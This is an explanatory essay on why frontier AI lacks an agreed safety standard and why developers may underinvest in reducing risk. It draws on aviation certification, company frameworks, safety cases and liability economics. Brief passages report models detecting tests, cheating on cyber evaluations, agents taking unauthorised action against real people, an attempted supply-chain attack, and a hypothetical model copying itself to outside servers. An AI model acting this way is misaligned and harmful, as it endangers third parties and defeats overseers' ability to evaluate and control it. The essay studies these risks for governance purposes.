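# Safety standards for frontier AI and the weak incentives to invest in reducing risk

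## What are safety standards for frontier AI, and what is the incentive gap?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, unlike systems built for a single job such as reading X-rays. Few companies build them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described the front of the field in late November 2026 as a contest among three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. In China the ability is spread across dozens of companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral. The number of developers matters because three firms in one country can agree on a rule far more easily than dozens of firms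 in several countries.

Frontier AI systems could do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, discusses criminals using models for cyberattacks, novices getting help with biological weapons, and systems escaping their operators' control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make weapons. Such safeguards are risk mitigations, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, vetting customers, and delaying a release for more tests. These measures all require money, take time or reduce sales. A safety standard would settle how much mitigation is enough, and the incentive gap concerns whether a developer has reason to invest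 in it.

### Four things people call a standard

Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), gives the word a demanding sense. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, means a detailed account, agreed among the parties, of what counts as safe and secure enough for the most capable systems. In ordinary discussion the word also covers several looser or narrower things:

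- Good practice, meaning what careful developers habitually do. Most of them publish a "system card" with each new model, which describes the tests they ran before release and the limits they know about.
- Company policy. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The level of ability that triggers the response is a capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, called for a halt to further development at its "Critical" threshold until the safeguards had caught up.
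- A technical standard, which a recognised standards organisation writes and adopts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee that has issued standards on the robustness of AI systems and on bias.
- A legal requirement. California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to disclose information about the risks of their models.

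A document can be a standard in one of these senses without meeting the demanding one. Brundage notes that some technical standards sit behind a paywall and have few readers, while an industry could share a detailed understanding of "safe enough" that no standards organisation had codified. Company policies fall short for a different reason, which is that each company wrote its own thresholds and responses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Bengio and colleagues record that the top tier of Meta's 2025 framework meant stopping development, whereas the top tier of Nvidia's meant a detailed risk assessment and a committee's approval.

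### What a mature standard looks like

Aircraft certification is a useful comparison because it has a regulator, a test and a pass mark, all of which frontier AI lacks. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the process into seven phases, and their order matters. The FAA first fixes the rules that a particular design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each rule, naming the test, analysis or simulation it will use to show compliance, and the FAA decides what result it will accept. Inspections and flight tests come next, and the FAA issues the type certificate, its official approval of the design, only after those. In the final phase, the FAA checks that the manufacturer can mass-produce the aircraft to that design and issues a separate production certificate. If a design has features that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write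 special conditions for it.

*Emergency evacuation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), sets one of these tests for airliners with more than 44 passenger seats. The manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get from the cabin to the ground within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions, normally by doing it with real people. The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) explains how to run the test. FAA observers should stand inside the cabin at the critical points and outside at each exit in use. Suppose the manufacturer wants approval for 440 passengers and only 420 get out in time. The FAA may then approve the aircraft for at most 420, which leaves airlines with 20 fewer seats to sell, and only after it has studied the video and the reasons for the failure. To try again, the manufacturer must find the cause, correct it, tell the FAA what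 it did, and recruit new passengers.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures of aircraft systems by severity and sets a maximum probability for each grade. A major failure, which significantly cuts safety margins, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure, which could kill or badly injure a few people, should happen no more than about once in ten million hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning on the order of once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total, so a given catastrophic failure that just met this limit would have roughly a 9% chance of happening at least once in the life of the fleet.

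Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They also found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the tests, sets the passing threshold and judges the results.

It may be possible to set a safety standard for AI before anyone can quantify its failures. The FAA exempts certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation aids, such as escape slides, from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The 90-second test is a similarly crude standard. It doesn't measure how likely passengers are to survive a crash, but outsiders can see whether a manufacturer has passed.

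Two other differences are harder to get around. Certifying a new type of aircraft takes between five and nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, which is long enough for several generations of AI models to come and go. Aircraft certification can also fail. The FAA spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA implemented part of it in 2024 guidance that puts more weight on manufacturers documenting how systems fail and how long pilots take to react. Even mature standards are based partly on past failures, and the hope for AI is to write a standard without needing accidents first.

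### Who pays when something goes wrong

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who chose the risky action. For example, a factory that spends less on filters keeps the savings, while its neighbours breathe the smoke. A public good is something that everyone can use whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's use does not use up. Street lighting is the standard example, since a lamp that one household pays for lights the road for everyone. Safety research is partly a public good, because a company that publishes a better way of catching dangerous behaviour in models also improves its rivals' products. A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm cuts safety because the others might. If one haulage company lets its drivers skip their rest breaks, a competitor that keeps the breaks will lose contracts because its deliveries take longer. Once both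 have dropped the breaks, they return to their old market shares, but there are more tired drivers on the road.

The incentive gap is the difference between what society gains from reducing risk and what the developer gains. In a hypothetical example, an extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million, including lost sales, and lowers the expected harm from a model by $100 million. The developer would have borne only $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits and departing customers, so the incentive gap is $90 million. Society would gain five times what the testing costs, but the developer would get back only half of what it spent, so it skips the extra month.

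A gap does not always lead to a bad decision. If the developer's own share of the harm were $30 million, it would run the tests out of self-interest, even though $70 million of the benefit would still go to other people. If a mitigation costs c and brings a gain of P to the developer and S to society, society wants it when S > c, but the developer adopts it only when P > c. The gap therefore leads to a bad decision only when P < c < S. How many such mitigations exist in frontier AI, and how much harm they would prevent, are empirical questions.

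There are reasons to expect developers to invest too little in reducing risk. Many of the harms would fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images that someone makes of a real person without consent, which harm the victim but don't appear as a cost in the developer's accounts. A company has even less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Bengio and colleagues say cautiously that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to do and what would be best for society. This argument is based on how markets work in general, not on measurements of what AI companies spend.

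### Standards, incentives and evidence

Brundage divides the governance of frontier AI into standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do. The aircraft evacuation test has all three. The standard is evacuation within 90 seconds, the incentive is that a manufacturer that misses it forfeits seats, and the evidence comes from observers at the exits.

Brundage would most like to see a US federal law that fines developers for breaking a specific set of standards and rewards them for reporting their mistakes honestly. The scheme could also work without fines, because insurers could charge careful developers less, government departments and large companies could refuse to buy from careless ones, and investors could ask about safety before they lend. Brundage wants several of these pressures at once, partly because a company that worries little about insurance premiums may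 worry a lot about lawsuits, and partly because an industry will find it harder to capture many independent sources of pressure than one.

Evidence can come from the developer's own disclosures, from outsiders or from insiders. Outside assessment ranges from testing the public version of a product to a full audit, in which outsiders examine non-public information, such as internal documents and training data, and judge whether the developer's safety claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses outside assessment. Insiders matter because the public can learn something from their silence. If employees can report a serious violation without losing their jobs and none of them does, that is some reason to think there was none, but their silence means very little if speaking up would end their careers.

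If any of these parts is missing, the others lose most of their force. Developers can abandon a rule that carries no penalty once it becomes inconvenient. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute is an advocacy group with firm views on how strict such pledges should be. Still, the companies had written the pledges themselves and could rewrite them with little consequence beyond some bad press. The same doubt applies to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI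 and Nvidia. They promise independent audits and stronger internal controls, but the commitments are voluntary, so "morally binding", the phrase in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, is a fair description.

A penalty without a rule is hard to apply. A court that wants to punish carelessness needs some idea of what care would have looked like, and an insurer that wants to reward care needs something to inspect. Strict liability is an exception, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so no one has to define care. But it works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay, and both are doubtful for the worst harms a frontier model might cause.

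Rules and penalties fail if nobody can see who complies. Car makers faced large fines for exceeding emissions limits, yet Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and ran the engine cleanly only during it. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, sometimes without anyone intending it. Brundage argues that AI developers that cannot verify each other's claims will suspect each other of cutting corners, and will then do the same.

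Evidence alone is not enough either. A system card may report that a model completed 40% of the steps in a simulated attack, but without a pass mark, readers cannot tell whether that result is acceptable.

Brundage cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of combining incentives, standards and outside assessment. Fines provide the incentive and a Code of Practice provides the standard, but the role of outside assessors was still being debated when he wrote. He does not present the scheme as complete, because governance also needs safety techniques that work, and fines won't produce techniques that haven't been invented.

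Most proposals for changing this situation rest on two factual claims. The first is that frontier AI has no agreed standard for what is safe enough. This claim would be false if the existing frameworks, codes and laws, despite their different wording, in practice required the same things at the same thresholds. The second is that developers invest less in reducing risk than society would want. This claim would be false if lawsuits, reputation and the developers' own fear of a disaster already made them bear most of the harm they might cause. Either claim could be true without the other, and the remedies differ. An agreed standard would help an industry that wants to be careful but doesn't know what to aim for, whereas one that knows but finds it too expensive needs stronger incentives to invest.

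## What standards exist, and why is there no agreed one?

Standards organisations, a US government agency, AI developers, the European Union and an international network of government institutes have all written documents on managing AI risks. Most describe a process for finding, measuring and reducing risks and keeping records. None defines an acceptable level of risk in terms that an outsider could measure, so none is a safety standard in Brundage's demanding sense.

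### ISO and NIST

ISO and the IEC published two standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation that builds or uses AI controls its risks. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, make someone responsible, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier can then inspect the organisation and issue a certificate, which confirms that it has a way of managing risk but not that a particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on the risk-management process and involves no certificate. Neither standard binds anyone unless a contract or a law refers to it.

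The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, in the same year. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", for example, an organisation should write down why it is building a system, what features the system needs, who has a stake in it and what is particular about the setting where people will use it. NIST says the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

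These documents fit frontier AI badly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the unsolved problems. The ISO standards mainly address narrow AI, which means systems built for one kind of job, and the standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose models became common. Risk management usually starts from a product's purpose. The maker of a system that reads X-rays can list the scans it will process, the staff who will use it and the ways a radiologist might misread its output. A single frontier model may draft contracts, debug software and answer chemistry questions, and what it can do depends on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Its developer therefore has to consider misuse as well as intended use. *Open Problems* finds that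 methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Standards also define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard for any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The difference matters for the incentive gap because, under ISO 31000, a company can "treat" a risk by transferring it to someone else or by accepting it. A developer could therefore treat its risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, although the insurance alone would make nobody safer. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such options from their analysis because these options do not reduce harm.

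### Company safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and that six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not. None of the twelve was Chinese, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework.

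The frameworks have much in common. METR lists their shared elements, including the conditions under which a company would stop a release or halt development, a schedule for testing, an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities, oversight of whether staff follow the policy, and a promise to update it.

Meta's 2025 framework starts from an outcome that Meta wants to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a company-sized network from start to finish without human help, even though the network has the latest security patches and requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta then describes a threat scenario, a concrete account of how an attacker would bring about that outcome, for example to extort a ransom, and lists the capabilities a model would need for its part in the scenario.

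Meta tests a model for those capabilities and judges how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do. The answer puts the model in one of three tiers:

- Moderate risk, if the model gives no significant help towards the scenario. Meta may release it with suitable safeguards.
- High risk, if the model helps significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible. Meta will not release it, limits access to a core research team, and works on mitigations that would bring the risk down to moderate.
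- Critical risk, if the model would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development and restricts access to a few experts. It also protects the model against theft, as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

The chain from outcome to safeguard is easy to follow, and Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest mark of any company for this kind of risk modelling, though it was only 41%. But Meta's framework does not quantify "significant" help. Two competent evaluators could therefore put a model in different tiers based on the same test results, and one tier allows release while the next forbids it.

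A tighter framework would pair two measurements. Stelling and colleagues call the first a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for how dangerous the model is, and the second a key control indicator, a proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too. A hypothetical rule might require that once a model breaks into three of ten practice networks, its filters stop at least 99 of every 100 attempts to use it for hacking. The developer would also have to explain why 99 is enough to keep the remaining risk below the level it has said it will tolerate, and would have to pause if the filters fell short of 99.

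Company frameworks have some legal force in California, which can now fine a large developer for breaking the one it has published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, publishes reports on its members' practices. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test for capabilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and is meant as a snapshot of current practice rather than any one organisation's method. Another of its reports covers mitigations such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, along with their known limits, but leaves out company security, risk governance and safety culture. These reports may help developers learn what their peers do, but they are a weak basis for a standard, since current practice may not be good enough.

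### The European Code and the institutes' guidance

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, identify the serious risks of its model, evaluate the model, put safeguards in place, and report on these steps when it brings the model to market. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is legally binding.

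The Code is more specific than the ISO standards in at least two ways. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the ability under test and not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It also covers models that the public can't yet use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that the Code, like laws in California and New York, requires developers to plan for the risks of using models inside the company. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. On the central question of how much risk is acceptable, though, the Code has each developer start by defining its own risk tiers and justifying the level it will accept.

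The newest document is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed in July 2026. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. According to AISI, members met in San Diego in 2025 to seek consensus on how to evaluate models.

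NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers voluntary guidance to outside evaluators. It advises them to first decide what the test is for and define the ability it is meant to measure. They should then choose a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and check that leading models do not already score too high on it to be told apart. Next, they should try to get the model to perform as well as it can, a step called capability elicitation, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless. If a program grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

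The advice is sensible but narrow. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, or "uplift studies", which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search. Company thresholds depend heavily on these tests. Uplift studies can help show whether a model would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, and agent tests can help show whether it could break into a network alone. NAAIMES also gives no guidance on how to interpret results, which is where a pass mark would belong. It plans to address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

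### How the company frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from a proposal for adapting to AI the risk management used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Frameworks scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher graded three of the four areas, another graded the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

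Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it combined the best treatment of each criterion found in any framework. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 70%, both average 45%, but the peer ceiling is 75%, the average of 80% and 70%.

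| Area | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Companies could have earned credit on this criterion by describing a scenario in words, without giving a probability. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. No company published estimates of how likely or how severe its threat scenarios were, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already considered.

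The researchers set an aspirational benchmark, so a low grade shows how far a company is from the standards of older industries and does not prove that it is reckless. They graded documents, so a company with good unpublished practices would do badly and one that ignored its own promises could do well. A company could also earn marks for a threshold that was far too high, because the criteria cover whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. Other graders rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The grades are also partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they assessed.

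The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings because readers can check whether a document contains a definition, and the finding holds for all twelve documents. It is also good evidence that frontier AI has no agreed standard of what is safe enough, since companies that have not stated how much risk they accept cannot have agreed on it.

### Why agreement is hard

There is no agreed standard partly because the tests do not yet rest on a settled science. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) suggests that a mature science would involve theories that lead to testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the test, and steady refinement of those instruments.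 It contrasts this with the habit of quickly producing fixed benchmarks.

AISI's work in 2026 shows that test results can depend heavily on the set-up. Standard tests cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task. When AISI raised those caps, its estimates of how capable models were, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the field was moving all changed. A rule that a model must not solve more than half of some set of hacking tasks would therefore mean little unless it also fixed the computing budget, and a determined attacker would not keep to that budget. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. If a model reaches the answer in a way the test's designers did not intend, its score may be a poor measure of the skill they wanted to test.

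Aviation standards can set numerical limits on failure because engineers know how components fail and have long flight records. Frontier AI has few recorded disasters, and a model's failures depend partly on what attackers try, which changes as they adapt. Each new model may also have abilities its predecessor lacked, so the old model's good record is only limited evidence about the new one. A developer that published a probability of catastrophe today would mostly be publishing its own judgement. The estimate could still be useful because others could challenge it, but two careful developers might differ by a factor of a hundred, with no experiment to show who was right.

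The pace of change is another reason there is no agreed standard. ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years to go from proposal to publication, and a leading developer may release many models in that time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a statement published on 12 October 2026, AISI says that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices people use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI is particularly worried that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model, and it sees an urgent need for new technical practices and controls. It wants to work these out with developers as best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements.

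AISI says that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests of cyber abilities in 2026. It later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. A safety standard that applied only from a model's release would not have covered this.

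Finally, the companies hold much of the knowledge that a standard would need. They have the unreleased models, the internal test results and many of the people who understand both. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill has gained it a lot, including access to models before release, but relying on it gives AISI reason to be careful about asking for things developers would dislike. The people best placed to say what a strict standard should contain often work for the companies that would have to pay to meet it.

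### Safety cases

Even if nobody can calculate the odds of a disaster, a developer can still make a safety case that others can inspect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for a test or a document to support.

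*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for one such argument, that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways a model could cause serious harm through hacking. For each one, the developer picks tasks that a model would have to be able to do to cause harm that way, and specifies how to run them. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it cannot do them, that it therefore could not carry out the attacks, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. A critic can challenge any of these steps, for instance by showing that the list left out a type of attack or that the testers gave the model too little computing power.

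This is an inability argument, and it no longer works once a model can do the tasks. Stelling and colleagues describe two others that a developer could then use. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even though the model is capable of it. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm at all. Both seem harder to establish. It is fairly easy to observe a model failing at a task, at least if it is trying, but a control argument has to account for attacks that nobody has thought of, and an alignment argument has to account for the possibility that the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

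OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further than most company documents. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Developers would then have to argue that their models are safe during development, when AISI now sees risks emerging, rather than just before release. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

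A developer writing a safety case also has to state what level of risk is acceptable. The format makes the developer's reasoning visible, which is an improvement on a system card that lists test results, but two developers could write equally well-organized cases for very different levels of risk. Someone still has to set the acceptable level, and someone other than the developer probably has to judge whether the argument shows that the system meets it.

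### Is it too early for a standard?

Given all this, some people would rather wait. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in policies that don't work, and one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. I see no reason to doubt either claim.

A rule could lock in a bad method. Suppose that a regulator in 2024 had picked a set of multiple-choice biology questions and fixed a pass mark. Leading models might soon have answered nearly all of them correctly, and the test could no longer have distinguished a worrying model from a very worrying one, yet developers would still have had to run it. A required test that used little computing power would have been worse, because it could have passed models that become dangerous when given more. NAAIMES raises another worry, that automatic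 grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to know.

Developers can also cite the immaturity of the science as a reason to do less. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere left nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework, saying that research into their likelihood was not mature enough. But weak research only makes the size of a risk uncertain, which doesn't justify leaving it out.

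The main argument against waiting is that a rule can require a process without locking in a particular method. For example, the EU Code calls for valid and reproducible evaluations without naming a benchmark. California's SB 53 applies this approach more broadly. As Singer and colleagues explain, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. That evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later. Waiting alone would not produce it, because companies hold much of it.

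Some tools for collecting information about AI incidents are still missing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) reports on a workshop about incidents involving "super intelligence" (SI), the term NIST now uses. Participants discussed gaps in how prepared organisations are. The report lists updated guidelines for responding to incidents, and ways of sharing information about them, as future work.

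Regular revision lets a company add better tests to its framework, but it also lets the company drop inconvenient promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible change from a retreat when the company published no record of what it had changed and why. Requiring such a record would take little effort and would not depend on advances in measurement.

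More fundamentally, a company can meet every process requirement and still set its thresholds too high to catch anything, so these requirements work only if somebody competent examines the substance. They also do not fully avoid entrenchment. Singer and colleagues themselves expect California's early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape how the state manages risk for years.

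The case for waiting is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that lack a scientific consensus from problems where people broadly agree on what to do but organisations have not done it. A numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe is the first kind of problem, and setting one now would be largely guesswork. Appointing a senior executive responsible for risk, or setting up an internal audit team, requires no new science. Yet in the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 0% for having such an executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Other high-risk industries use these arrangements to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and immature measurement does not explain why most AI developers had not written them into their frameworks.

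## Why might a firm spend less on safety than society would want?

A developer that had no competitors and understood the risks could still spend too little on safety. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, the developer cannot lose more than it owns, and other companies can use what it learns without paying for it. Each of these reduces the developer's benefit from a mitigation without reducing society's.

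### Harm to people who never bought the product

If a model keeps inventing court cases, law firms will pay less for it or cancel their subscriptions, so the developer has a reason to fix the fault even if nobody sues. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls accidents that hurt customers "product accidents" and those that hurt third parties "non-product accidents". One of his examples of a non-product accident is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims of those crimes may not be customers, so they can't put the same pressure on the developer by cancelling subscriptions.

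Victims could sue, and a court that made the developer pay in full would solve this part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law is adequate. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially since developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk. The company that trained the model may also share responsibility with the one that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. If victims recover a tenth of their losses on average, the developer has no more financial reason to prevent $100 million of harm to them than to prevent $10 million of damage to its own offices.

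### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. A defendant who can't pay in full is called "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

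Let p be the chance of an accident, L the harm it would do, and A the value of the firm. Then:

- Society's expected loss = p × L
- The firm's expected loss = p × min(L, A), where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two

Shavell's model counts only the assets a party holds now. For a company, market value is a better measure of what the owners can lose, because if the firm goes bankrupt they also lose its future profits.

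Suppose a developer worth $400 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, but the firm's is only $0.4 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save society $2.5 billion in expectation but the firm only $0.2 billion, so a firm that cares only about its own value wouldn't buy it. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the firm's incentive to invest in safety, since they assume that victims could trace the harm and take everything the firm owns.

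A firm also spends too little when it can choose any level of spending. If x is the amount it spends on care and p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, society wants to minimise x + p(x)L. The firm should then keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. Instead, it minimises x + p(x)A and stops when one more dollar saves it only one dollar. In the example, L is 12.5 times A, so the firm stops while its last dollar still prevents $12.50 of expected harm.

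Firms have even less incentive to invest in measures that make a disaster less severe. A response plan that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $4 billion to society in expectation, but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt in either case.

Shavell finds that limited assets also lead firms to engage in too much risky activity. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million. In the AI example, if the model earned the developer $3 billion and had no other benefits, the developer would build it even though society expected to lose $5 billion.

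The firm's incentive depends somewhat on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so buying the safeguard only halves its expected loss. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. If proper care included the safeguard, buying it would remove the whole expected loss of $0.4 billion. The safeguard still costs more than that, but a firm would buy the safeguard once the firm was worth $1 trillion, rather than the $2 trillion needed under strict liability. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give firms with limited assets stronger incentives, provided that courts can determine what proper care is.

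In some cases, limited assets instead lead a firm to take too much care. A firm that may go bankrupt anyway is partly spending its creditors' and victims' money on precautions, so they cost it less. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, argue that this effect never leads to too much care when precautions only reduce the size of the harm. The effect is also very small for rare disasters. In the example, it would reduce the real cost of the $1 billion safeguard by about half a million dollars.

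People disagree about how much the cap on losses matters in frontier AI. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, used to argue that it was the industry's main problem but has changed his mind. He asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Many start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. These figures are from 2025, but growth since then would strengthen Trout's point. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

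I think Trout is right about a $20 billion accident, but his test doesn't settle the question for much larger ones. He chose that figure because he was studying insurance. A developer with $400 billion in assets could pay for a $20 billion loss in full, so the cap on what it can pay has no effect. If the loss were $5 trillion, the cap would remove over nine-tenths of the expected loss from the developer's calculation. The judgment-proof problem therefore mostly concerns catastrophes, at least for the richest developers.

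### Knowledge that other companies can use

A firm may also spend too little on research into making models safe. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private companies invest too little in invention because others can copy their ideas. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading developers to release small versions of their models, applies this argument to AI safety. Outside researchers could study the small models and develop safety tools that also work on the large ones, including tools that no single developer would have paid for.

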